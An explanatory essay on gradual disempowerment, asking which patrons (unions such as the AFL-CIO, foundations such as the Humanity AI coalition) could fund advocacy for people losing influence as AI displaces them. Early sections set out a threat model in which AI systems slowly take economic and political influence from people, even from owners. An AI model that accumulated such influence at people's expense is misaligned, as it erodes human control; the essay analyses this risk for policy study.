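# Who could pay for organized representation of human interests as AI displaces people

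## Why representing people against loss of influence to AI needs a patron

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI systems replace human participation step by step, without any sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) introduced the term, and most later writing on the subject starts from its argument. People facing such a loss usually defend themselves through organized representation, meaning standing organizations that bargain, lobby, litigate, campaign or mobilize on behalf of a group. Someone has to pay for these organizations' staff and rent. A patron is a person or body that pays for an advocacy organization whose benefits go mainly to others. Unions, foundations, governments, AI companies and people who grew rich from AI could all be patrons. But AI may impoverish some of them and enrich others,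 and those it enriches may have the least reason to pay.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures mostly give people a good part of what they want, and ask what keeps it that way. People deliberately influence these systems when they vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. The systems also need people in order to run, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society where they didn't. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labor has stayed near 60% for over a century. An economy in which people do most of the work and most of the buying will tend to make things people want, whether or not anyone intends it.

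States have also relied on citizens for taxes, administrative work, and service as soldiers and police. The need for soldiers constrains even dictators, because troops with families in the population may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Culture has depended on people to consume it and pass it on. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear along with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful a successful ideology could be.

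AI weakens employers' and governments' need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still decides what to calculate and why. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both eventually, and expect competition to push employers and governments into using it. A company that insists on human decisions falls behind one that does not, and states face the same pressure from their rivals. As people are needed less, their deliberate means of control also weaken. Strikers have no leverage over an employer who can do without them. Citizens may keep the vote while governments face less risk in ignoring it, especially once the police and army consist largely of machines that cannot refuse orders.

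Two further effects make the loss hard to reverse. First, where a system already rewards something bad for people, such as addictive media, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Second, losses in one system spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profit on shaping policy and public opinion, which helps them replace more people. Replacing people therefore reduces the public's resources while increasing its opponents' budgets. In the mild outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In the extreme outcome, they cannot secure food, land or energy because competitors use these more profitably.

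All of this is reasoning from mechanisms and historical analogy. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still need to develop measures of human influence, and *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, expresses great uncertainty about how likely any of the scenarios are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That is a fair criticism of the scenarios' later stages, but the question of who pays for advocacy arises as soon as people lose some of their bargaining power while AI companies gain money to spend. This could happen long before AI does everything, or even if it never does.

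### Loss to AI systems and loss to AI owners

"Loss of influence to AI" can mean two things. In a loss to AI systems, influence passes from people to the AI, and owners suffer along with everyone else. In a loss to AI owners, influence passes from most people to the few who own or control AI.

The illustration from 80,000 Hours shows how even the people at the top of a company could lose influence to AI systems. A financial firm installs AI traders and beats its rivals, which then copy it. Later, a corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. The directors keep their seats but have little power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes an earlier stage, in which workers compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If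 those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects values their human members would not have expressed unaided, people start to lose influence while a person is still nominally in charge.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, gives a good reason to doubt that owners would lose control too. If AI reliably does what its controllers want, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were about to lose control. Since they deal with each other repeatedly, they could cooperate to prevent it. The notes put the disempowerment of all humans in such a world at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is the author's guess after a couple of days' reading, and it depends heavily on the assumption that AI is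 reliable. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could oversee AI labor at the speed and scale at which it would run. Still, the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who claims that the owners will certainly lose control along with everyone else.

An owner who fears losing control to AI systems has a selfish reason to fund certain limits, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions or restrictions on AI systems holding property, but also a selfish reason to resist advocacy against the concentration of power in owners. Solving the first problem can leave the second untouched. An AI that obeys its owner perfectly prevents the loss of control to AI systems, but it also frees the owner from depending on employees who might object. Funding work to make AI obedient is therefore not the same as funding representation for the people it displaces. In the 80,000 Hours account, early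 adopters also gain power first and lose it only afterwards, so they may see no reason to pay in the years when their money would do the most good.

### Would owning capital be enough?

The main economic objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that people may not need to be economically useful as long as they own things. When AI does all the work, the income goes to the AI's owners, who are human. AI could invest the money for them with superhuman skill. Even if AI systems somehow earned wages of their own, the ease of copying them might push those wages down to running costs, and governments could tax whatever remained. People with money would also keep shaping culture, because they would still be the ones buying it.

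This point is strong for humanity as a whole, but it offers little to most individuals, because by the notes' own forecast only a small fraction of humans will own the capital that matters. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives US figures for the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no stock in 2022.

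What people own matters as well as how much. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, usually their own home, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or running robots. Many of the companies that stand to gain most from AI are private and closed to small investors. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell calculates that if all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the US income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Since the rich actually hold a more favorable mix, the US Gini would probably be even higher than 0.75.

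In the past, extra machines made workers more valuable, so wages rose as capital accumulated, and capital's share of income in rich countries stayed between 20 and 40%. Full automation would remove this check on inequality, and those who save more and earn higher returns would pull steadily away from the rest. But as Trammell grants, labor's share could hold steady or even rise as long as some essential work still needs people.

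Economic models from 2026 point to similar conclusions, though their results depend on their assumptions. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), capital's share of income approaches 100% under full automation, while ownership of capital stays highly unequal. If a tax on capital paid for a basic income, capital owners would have an incentive to lobby for keeping the basic income growing more slowly than the economy. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) includes a milder case in which automation raises total consumption, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would have without it. Blocking automation looks like a poor answer, however, since in another of that model's scenarios it cuts total consumption by about 15% and the capital stock by almost 40%. Automation would leave a great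 deal to share out, but how a country shares it is a political matter, and unorganized people do badly in politics.

Ownership may not secure influence even for those who have it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Spreading shares more widely would help with income, but a million people with a few shares each could not easily control how the company spends its lobbying budget. Their interest is diffuse, meaning that very many people share it but each has too little at stake to organize for it alone.

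### Why the people affected will not pay by themselves

David Hume described the difficulty with diffuse interests in the eighteenth century. Two neighbors can easily agree to drain a meadow, he wrote, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that this happens when each person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, people lose more by contributing than they gain from their own contribution, and one person's choice has little effect on anyone else's. The economist Mancur Olson made the problem central to the study of politics in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that it grows with the size of the group, so small, tightly knit interests tend to beat large, loose ones in a democracy.

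Suppose a rule about AI would be worth $50 a year to each of 200 million people, or $10 billion a year in total, and would cost five firms $1 billion a year each. The public would gain twice what the firms would lose, but the rule may still fail because each firm has far more reason to spend money opposing it than any one person has to spend money supporting it.

To see how lopsided this is, suppose, using made-up figures, that $100 million spent by either side shifts the odds of the rule passing by 20 percentage points, that every dollar has the same effect, and that only one year's gains and losses count. Someone who gives $50 to the campaign for the rule raises its chances by one in ten million, which is worth about $1,000 to the public as a whole but only five ten-thousandths of a cent to the giver. A firm that spends $20 million opposing the rule lowers its chances by 4 points. That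 saves the firm $40 million in expected losses, double what it spent, not counting what it saves the other four firms. The firms can also free-ride on each other, but they are so few and have so much at stake that each can profit by paying alone.

Fifty cents from each of the 200 million beneficiaries would match the firms' $100 million, but finding them, persuading them and collecting the money would cost more than fifty cents each. Gradual disempowerment makes the problem worse because the losses come one job category or public office at a time, so an ordinary person never has much more than the $50 at stake at once.

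Real people are less calculating than this, and many do give to causes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that experiments confirm Hume's suspicion that such goodwill fades as groups get bigger. Olson's remedy was to sell members something on the side. A union, for example, can offer cheap insurance and spend part of its members' dues on the common cause. This has worked at least once. Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, describes how the AARP and a linked association of retired Americans grew from 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979 by offering medical insurance, tours and discounts. Few groups have managed to copy them, and only about 15% of the citizen groups in Walker's survey offered insurance.

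### What a patron adds

A patron can pay without waiting for the 200 million. In Walker's survey of 564 US associations, which left out unions and corporations, 89% of citizen groups had received outside money to get started, against 34% of groups whose members came from profit-making business. A trade association can begin with a handful of firms that already know each other, but a citizen group has to find scattered people who have never met, so it needs paid staff almost from the first day. It also needs money after public attention fades. Nownes and Neeley (1996), in *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization*, found that many founders act in response to a particular event, and public attention to an event rarely lasts as long as the work of changing a law. They also found that most public interest groups owed their existence to independent founders and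 only a minority began at a patron's request, so patrons shouldn't get too much credit. This is compatible with Walker's figure, since someone can found a group unprompted and still need another person's money to hire anyone. Walker's figure covers only groups that still existed in 1980, so it doesn't show how many others failed for lack of a patron.

### Four questions for every patron

Patrons have their own interests, and their money tends to move advocates toward the goals and methods the patrons prefer. Researchers call this channeling. AI could also change both a patron's wealth and its interests while the advocacy is under way, perhaps until most patrons' interests converge. Four questions help in judging any patron.

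1. What is its funding base, and how does AI change it? The funding base is the stream of income or assets from which the patron pays, such as dues, taxes, an endowment or AI company shares. Mass layoffs would shrink a union's dues and could raise the value of a foundation's AI shares in the same month.

2. What does it gain or lose if the advocacy succeeds? A patron that owns a tenth of one of the five firms in the example stands to lose $100 million a year from the rule. It may support the rule anyway, out of conviction or from fear of AI systems escaping everyone's control. Its conviction then has to hold against a cost that rises with its fortune.

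3. Who can cut the money off? It might be a donor who changes their mind, a board, a legislature at the next budget, or members who stop paying. The threat can work without anyone carrying it out, because an organization that needs a renewal next spring has reason to be careful this autumn.

4. To whom does it answer? Union members can vote out their leaders, and voters can replace a government. A foundation whose trustees choose their own successors may answer to none of the people it means to help. Here the third and fourth questions pull against each other, since an endowment that no outsider can cut off is safe from angry AI owners and equally safe from the public in whose name it spends.

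## Labor unions: the AFL-CIO and bargaining over AI

Unions come closer than any other patron to sharing the interests of the people they represent, because those people pay for them. Members pay dues, often a small percentage of their wages, to a local union. The local passes part of the money to a national union, and most national unions pay a charge per member to the AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 unions with nearly 15 million workers. Federal law requires most locals to elect their officers at least every three years and national unions at least every five, so members can vote out leaders who neglect them. AI owners can't simply cut off this money, but it comes out of wages, which members may lose if AI replaces them.

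### What the AFL-CIO asks for

The AFL-CIO launched its Workers First Initiative on AI in October 2025. According to the AFL-CIO's announcement, the initiative combines a set of principles with a nationwide program to educate and mobilize workers. It also supports a task force on state laws, led by the heads of the Massachusetts and California federations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the task force planned to write model bills for state politicians and help unions raise AI in contract talks. The AFL-CIO also has a Technology Institute that works on technology policy, which its president, Liz Shuler, created in 2021. Smith (2026) reported in *Former NLRB Chairman Joins AFL-CIO Tech Institute* that the institute's new director is Lauren McFerran, a former chair of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law on unions.

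The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out eight principles, including that employers should negotiate with unions before adopting AI and that workers who lose their jobs to it should get advance notice, income support and retraining. A person should review automated decisions about hiring, pay, discipline and firing, and workers should be able to appeal. Under other principles, AI companies would need consent to train on creative work and would have to pay for it, unions would have a place in publicly funded AI research, and using AI to undermine elections would be penalized. None of the eight includes a share in the ownership or profits of AI companies. The principles would protect people's influence as workers, which unions know how to do, but would do much less for people in an economy that needed few workers.

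In Washington, the Tech Institute backs bills such as the No Robot Bosses Act and the Stop Spying Bosses Act. In May 2026 it helped lead a joint letter to Congress with the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, and two other groups. The letter, published in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), supports federal rules that protect workers but leave states free to go further, and opposes President Trump's attempts to block state AI laws. According to the letter, the AI industry, its investors and lobbyists spent hundreds of millions of dollars in one year pressing Congress to block those laws too.

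Only about eight of the letter's 42 eventual signatories are unions or union federations. Most of the rest are civil rights groups, legal organizations, think tanks and AI policy groups. Unions can bring such groups together, but a coalition like this also needs funders that don't depend on dues.

Congress has passed none of this. McFerran described federal progress as "baby steps" and blamed the industry's lobbying budgets. By November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* was urging Congress to strengthen bargaining through bills like the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form unions and costlier for employers to obstruct them. This makes sense because a specific AI rule soon goes out of date, while a strong union can keep negotiating. But it requires Congress to pass a major labor law when it won't pass even modest AI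 rules.

### Contract clauses on AI

Unions have had more success in contract negotiations. The president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, said it had 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions (Axios, *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*).

One of these contracts covers about 260 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. According to the union's account in Press Gazette, Politico must "give 60 days' notice and engage in good-faith bargaining" before it introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. A person must also oversee any use of AI. The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) describes how Politico launched two AI products without notice or bargaining. One published live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and the other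 wrote reports for paying subscribers. The union filed grievances in August 2024, an arbitrator ruled in its favor in November 2025, and Politico agreed to shut both products down.

This was a victory over AI that management had already put to use, but it took fifteen months, and the election was long over by then. The clause also gives the journalists a right to notice and negotiation, but not a veto. If Politico had waited 60 days, bargained in good faith and put an editor in charge, it could probably have launched something similar.

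Microsoft's union contract at its video game company ZeniMax covers over 300 game testers. According to CODE-CWA, the Communications Workers of America's campaign to organize technology workers, the contract commits ZeniMax to uses of AI that make workers more productive without harming them. ZeniMax must also notify the union when AI may affect members' work, and bargain over the impacts if the union asks. These terms are weaker than those Axios described, which require AI to support workers rather than replace them and Microsoft to negotiate before it deploys new tools. Bargaining over impacts generally means discussing matters such as workload, retraining and severance, while the company still decides whether to use the tool.

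Oakland's city workers won something closer to job security in autumn 2026. Newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία* reports that 94.1% of those voting in their union backed a strike, with demands that included a guarantee that nobody would lose a job or face discipline because of AI. The city wanted to avoid a strike and agreed to a three-year deal that obliges it to retrain or reassign workers whose jobs automation threatens, instead of laying them off. Yassin (2026), in *In the Details, Week Ending Wrap Up, 11/1/2026*, called the deal tentative and described raises of 2.5%, 2.5% and 4% over the three years, so the workers don't seem to have accepted a pay freeze in exchange for the AI clause.

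A union has to enforce even a good contract clause. Yale's agreement with its clerical and technical workers requires 90 days' notice of technological change. According to Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026), the unions say Yale introduced an AI tool without giving notice. Even if they are right, they will have to prove it and pay for any dispute that follows. One grievance costs little, but a union could have dozens if every department gets new software.

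### California's law on firing by AI

On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which prohibits employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or fire an employee. The law takes effect in July 2027. If an employer relies primarily on an automated system's output, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system, and the employee can ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

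The California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) names the California Federation of Labor Unions as the bill's sponsor, which in California means the organization that proposes a bill to a legislator and usually leads the lobbying for it. The Teamsters co-sponsored it. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed it, citing compliance costs and lawsuits. Unions had also backed an earlier version, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025. HR Dive reported his complaint that its notification rules would cover "even the most innocuous tools" and that its restrictions were too broad. A group without permanent staff might have given up after the veto, but the federation returned with SB 947 the next year.

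The law that labor won is narrower than the vetoed bill. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the vetoed bill would have covered hiring, promotions, evaluations and job assignments, and would have protected independent contractors. The new law covers only discipline and firing, and only employees. The draft that the Assembly committee considered in June 2026 still included contractors, so contractors, the workers least likely to have a union representing them, lost their protection during the last few months of negotiation.

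The law regulates how an employer decides to fire someone but doesn't stop an employer from replacing people with AI. A company can still close a department and give the work to software, provided a person makes the decision. A companion law, SB 951, deals with such layoffs but only requires disclosure, so unions got much better information about displacement but very little power to prevent it. When an employer already has to give notice of a mass layoff, and AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the notice must list the jobs affected, the functions the employer is automating and the type of technology. In June the committee described that bill as requiring at least 90 days' notice before any technological displacement.

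Some other new California laws go further for particular jobs. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists one that bars the state university system from replacing faculty with AI, and another that requires public school employees to be people. A teachers' or faculty union sponsored each. Shuler credits the whole package to the labor movement and says it passed despite millions of dollars of corporate lobbying. She has an obvious interest in saying so, and Newsom had his own reasons to draw a contrast with the White House. Still, it is hard to see who else would have written these bills and kept bringing them back.

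### Who falls outside

Unions represented about 16.5 million US workers in 2025, the most in 16 years, according to Economic Policy Institute figures reported by Axios. But this was only 11.2% of workers. Coverage was about 36% among education, training and library employees, 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. Programmers and financial analysts do the kind of work that companies are now trying to give to AI, and nearly all of them lack a union contract.

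The figures count only people with jobs. Someone displaced by AI usually stops paying dues and loses any say in what the union asks for next. A graduate who can't find a first job has never had a say. Retired people have some representation, since the AFL-CIO supports an organization for union retirees, but most retirees never belonged to a union. Consumers are represented only where their interests match those of workers.

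Union members' interests sometimes match other people's. The Communications Workers of America sponsored a California law that requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request, which helps both callers and call center workers. The Economic Policy Institute and the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute have also published proposals for better unemployment insurance, so unions don't ignore people without work. But a union must answer first to its paying members, whose interests can conflict with other people's.

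Unions disagree about data centers, for example. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) describes communities that oppose new ones because of water use, electricity bills, noise and pollution. Nurses', professors' and flight attendants' unions support a bill to pause construction until Congress passes safeguards, while other unions want the construction jobs. Electricians elect their union's leaders to find them work, so it is legitimate for those leaders to welcome a data center. But an office worker who loses a job to the AI in that data center will need someone else to object on their behalf.

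### When wages shrink, so do dues

If AI displaces workers, a union could lose dues income when its members need it most. Suppose a union has one million members who earn an average of $60,000 and pay 1.5% of it in dues. They pay an average of $900 a year, so the union collects $900 million. If AI then reduces membership by 30% and the average wage of those who remain by 20%, the union has 700,000 members who earn an average of $48,000 and pay $720. Its income falls by 44%, to $504 million.

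The money left for politics would probably fall even faster. Much of what a union collects pays for negotiating contracts and handling grievances, which doesn't get cheaper when members earn less. If this work costs a hypothetical $630 per member, the union starts with $270 per member for everything else, or $270 million. After the losses it has $90 per member, or $63 million. Dues fall by 44%, but the money available for lobbying, organizing new workplaces and helping people who aren't members falls by 77%. The real fall could be larger, since AI would bring more grievances.

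Raising the dues rate from 1.5% to about 2.7% would restore the $900 million, but it would mean asking people who have just taken a 20% pay cut to pay more, and many of them can refuse. Unions can't make public employees, or private employees in about half the states, pay for a contract. Workers in a unionized workplace get its benefits whether or not they join, so unions face the free-rider problem Olson described, even though they were supposed to solve it.

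A union can draw on savings for a few bad years, and it may own investments that gain from AI, but neither would make up for a permanent loss of members.

### Would threatened workers organize?

AI could increase union membership instead of reducing it, because frightened workers may join unions. In the example, growing to 1.25 million members would bring the union's dues back to $900 million despite the 20% wage cut.

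There is some evidence for this. The number of workers with union representation has risen to its highest in 16 years. A software engineer in an office workers' union told Axios of a "large groundswell" of organizing among technology workers, who had learned that good performance didn't protect them from layoffs. Yale's unions held their largest rally since 1983. *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says* (Ryan, 2026) reports that workers trust unions more than either political party to push for AI policies that protect them, although this finding comes from the AFL-CIO's own poll.

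Many well-paid technology workers used to feel they didn't need a union, and Tim Newman of the advocacy group TechEquity told Axios that layoffs are now shattering this "illusion of protection." But even after workers organize, winning a contract can take years. ZeniMax's testers bargained for over two years to get their first one, even though Microsoft had stayed neutral while they organized. An employer that expects to need half as many programmers in two years has a strong incentive to negotiate slowly.

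The actors' and writers' unions won limits on AI in 2023 by striking when studios couldn't make films without them. If workers organize only after AI can do most of their work, a strike may just speed up their replacement. The best time for programmers to organize was probably before AI could do much of their work, though they felt no need to then.

Union growth so far is also small compared with the number of workers without a union. Coverage is 11.2%, which leaves about 130 million workers without one. Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that union density alone sometimes isn't enough, and proposes bargaining for whole industries at once. This could protect workers whose workplace never organized, but it would usually need new laws. Workers threatened by AI may well organize more, which could keep unions strong for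 years in hospitals, schools and city governments. More organizing seems much less likely to save unions in the jobs that AI replaces first.

### The ban on employers' money for unions

If a union's dues fall short, US law bars employers, the most obvious alternative funders, from making up the difference. Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 prohibits an employer from dominating a labor organization or contributing "financial or other support to it." Congress was responding to company unions, which employers had set up and funded, often to keep independent unions out. A company union could hear workers' complaints, but it could hardly lead a strike against the company that funded it.

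Congress banned employers from funding labor organizations, rather than requiring disclosure or letting employers pay as long as they didn't interfere, because an organization can become dependent on an employer without any interference. In 1939 the Supreme Court applied the law to an employee committee at a Virginia shipyard, even though the workers seemed content with the committee and had voted to keep it. The committee's structure gave the company too much control, whatever the company intended.

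The ban can stop employers from setting up committees that some workers would find useful, and it leaves workers without representation when they can't form an independent union. Congress passed a bill to loosen the ban in 1996, but President Clinton vetoed it. Germany and Austria avoid part of the dilemma by requiring funding for workers' representation by law, so employers can't choose to withdraw it.

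The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funded, illustrates both sides of the argument. The Machinists union created the guild in New York City in 2016 under an agreement with Uber. The arrangement was possible because Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors, and the Act protects only employees. Guild representatives could meet Uber's managers regularly and help drivers appeal when the company removed them from the app. In return, the guild reportedly agreed not to strike or campaign for employee status for five years. A rival group, the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, called the guild a company union.

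The guild successfully campaigned for a tipping option, which Uber added in 2017, and for a minimum pay rule of about $17 an hour after expenses, which New York City adopted in 2018. Tips cost Uber little, but the pay rule cost it a significant amount, so the guild was willing to fight its funder over pay. But it had given up fighting for employee status, which would have threatened Uber's business model and given drivers the right to form an ordinary union. The Taxi Workers Alliance, which Uber did not fund, helped drivers win a state ruling in 2018 that treated them as employees for unemployment insurance.

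The drivers had no legal right to make Uber negotiate, and many needed help with an unfair removal that week, not a court victory years later, so it would be too simple to say that Uber bought them off. But this is an unusually visible case of channeling. Uber tolerated demands that raised its costs and paid for an organization that had promised not to make the demand it feared most.

### AI companies' money for the teachers' union

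In practice, Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act bans employers from supporting organizations that represent their own workers. The ban is based on the assumption that the employer is the party with opposed interests, but with AI that party may be the company that sells the employer its software. The Act also doesn't cover public school teachers at all. An AI company can therefore give money to a teachers' union, and three have done so.

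In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, which has about 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years. OpenAI promised $10 million over the same period, including $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic promised $500,000 for the first year. The academy, based in New York City, offers free training to the union's members, starting with schoolteachers, and aims to reach 400,000 educators in five years.

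The union's president, Randi Weingarten, argued that AI was already in classrooms and that teachers should help decide how schools use it. On this view, the union is better placed to design the training than a software company or a hurried school district. The companies said they would also learn from teachers what schools need. Critics answered that training teachers to use chatbots is a way to sell chatbots, and that the union was lending its credibility to companies whose products might harm students or eventually replace its members. Arria describes similar resistance from rank-and-file workers to union leaders who embrace AI.

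The money doesn't seem to have silenced the union. It signed the May 2026 letter to Congress, and its California affiliate sponsored the law that requires public school employees to be people. These signs are encouraging, but neither is a hard test of the union's independence. A company that sells AI to teachers can accept a law that keeps its customers in the classroom. A union campaign to keep that company's chatbots out of schools would be a better test.

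The union could also have paid for the academy from dues and owed the companies nothing, though it would have had less money for other work. Spread over five years and 1.8 million members, $23 million comes to about $2.60 per member a year. A union that had just lost 44% of its dues would find the same offer much harder to refuse.

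## Independent foundations: the Humanity AI coalition

A private foundation usually begins with a gift from one donor or family, which it invests and spends slowly. Its income doesn't come from wages, so layoffs that would ruin a union might barely affect it. But the people it is meant to help can't vote out its trustees.

Ten US foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation explained at the launch that each member would give some of the money through its own grants, in line with the coalition's aims, and that the rest would go through a pooled fund run by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a charity that manages giving for other donors. The launch announcements didn't include the split between the two. The split matters because anyone can count the pooled grants, but it's hard to tell whether a member's own grant is new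 money or something it would have funded anyway.

The coalition's five priorities are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to a handful of companies, so the main worry is that people will lose out to AI's owners, not to AI systems. The labor priority is that AI should enhance people's work instead of replacing them. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) instead describes this priority as equipping workers with tools to thrive in an economy that AI is changing. A foundation could satisfy the second version by paying for retraining, which does nothing for workers' bargaining power. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025), each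 member must make grants in at least one of the five areas, so a member could meet its commitment by funding only the arts.

Split evenly among its members, Humanity AI's $500 million comes to $10 million per member per year. The Ford Foundation has an endowment of $16 billion, and US law requires it to pay out around $800 million a year. An average share of Humanity AI would be a little over 1% of that payout. The members could afford far more if their trustees decided that representing people against AI owners mattered more than other causes.

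### Where the first $8 million went

The pooled fund made its first grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists grants of $500,000 each to ten organizations and $3 million for AI Civics, a project that the research institute Data & Society leads with the Digital Public Library of America. The remaining $10 million was for an open call later in the year.

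Sorting the grants by the work they pay for gives roughly this picture:

| Work the grant pays for | Grantees | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Policy advocacy | AI Now Institute, Center for Democracy and Technology, TechEquity | $1.5 million |
| Research and accountability work with affected communities | Distributed AI Research Institute, Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $1 million |
| Policy analysis and meetings between sectors | Council on Foreign Relations, Partnership on AI | $1 million |
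| Journalism | Pulitzer Center | $0.5 million |
| Guidance for colleges adopting AI | Student Defense | $0.5 million |
| Art and public memory | Kinfolk Tech | $0.5 million |
| Public discussion in libraries | Data & Society, Digital Public Library of America | $3 million |

Three of the twelve grantees do the kind of work that includes lobbying, and they received 19% of the money. None of the twelve is a union. Student Defense began as a group of lawyers who sue on behalf of students, and it still litigates, but its grant is for practical guidance on AI. The Partnership on AI is useful for meeting large AI developers, but people are unlikely to organize against them there because those developers are members.

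Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* describes the same grants under the heading "Building Power, Not Just Commentary" and mentions community organizing among the grantees' work. That description seems generous, because advocacy and organizing together received $2.5 million of the $8 million, even if the two groups that work with affected communities count as organizers. The rest went to work that may inform people or bring them together but doesn't by itself put pressure on anyone.

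This choice has reasonable defenses. A new fund can quickly give money to groups that already have staff and a record, while finding local organizations takes longer. A policy fight also needs research. AI Civics might even help with the problem of scattered people who have never met, because a library can reach people who belong to no organization. But a discussion in a library gives people influence only if an organization carries their conclusions to an employer or a legislature and keeps pressing for them.

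### The open call

The second round comes much closer to funding organized representation. In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for the $10 million, with a deadline of October 21. The call covers education, labor and the economy, and humanities and culture, but not the coalition's other two priorities, democracy and security. Projects must be community-led, which Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) defines as the people most affected setting the goals and driving the work. Its examples include workers organizing around enforceable standards for AI at work and a coalition of workers challenging AI surveillance.

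Humanity AI won't fund projects that mainly do research, teach people to use AI tools, or promote the spread of particular AI systems. The teachers' academy that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for mainly teaches people to use AI tools, so the foundations are deliberately funding different work from the companies.

Grants run from $75,000 to $1 million and last up to three years. Where feasible, Humanity AI will pay at the start of the grant period, which gives a group some protection if the funder dislikes what it does in the second year. The program's weak points are its size and its eligibility rules. If the average grant were $300,000 over three years, the call would support about 33 projects at $100,000 a year each, perhaps enough for one organizer per project. The lead organization must be a tax-exempt charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Unions have a different tax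 status, so a local union would have to find a charity to apply on its behalf.

### What US law lets a foundation pay for

Section 4942 of the US tax code requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of the value of its investments each year. Grants and the reasonable costs of running the grant program both count toward this. The OpenAI Foundation, which is far richer than any of the ten, is exempt. Foundations that the rule covers can give more than 5%. In 2020 Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Doris Duke, all now members of Humanity AI, borrowed money to give more during the pandemic. Ford alone borrowed $1 billion. They could do the same for AI if they came to believe that advocacy is worth much more now than it will be in twenty years.

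Section 4945 limits how a private foundation can spend its money. The foundation may not support or oppose candidates, and if it pays for lobbying, it owes a tax of 20% of the amount, with much heavier penalties if it doesn't correct the mistake. Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation by approaching legislators about a bill or urging the public to do so. It doesn't include suing a company, commenting on an agency's proposed regulations, or helping workers win a contract clause. Publishing research that reaches a firm conclusion about a bill doesn't count either, as long as the research presents the facts fairly and doesn't tell readers to contact their legislators.

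A foundation can also give general funding to a charity that lobbies, provided it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. If it funds a specific project, its grant can't exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. For example, if a campaign for better notice of AI layoffs costs $1 million, of which $200,000 is for lobbying, a foundation may give up to $800,000. Humanity AI's pooled fund is held by a public charity, so the near-total ban on lobbying by private foundations doesn't apply to it directly.

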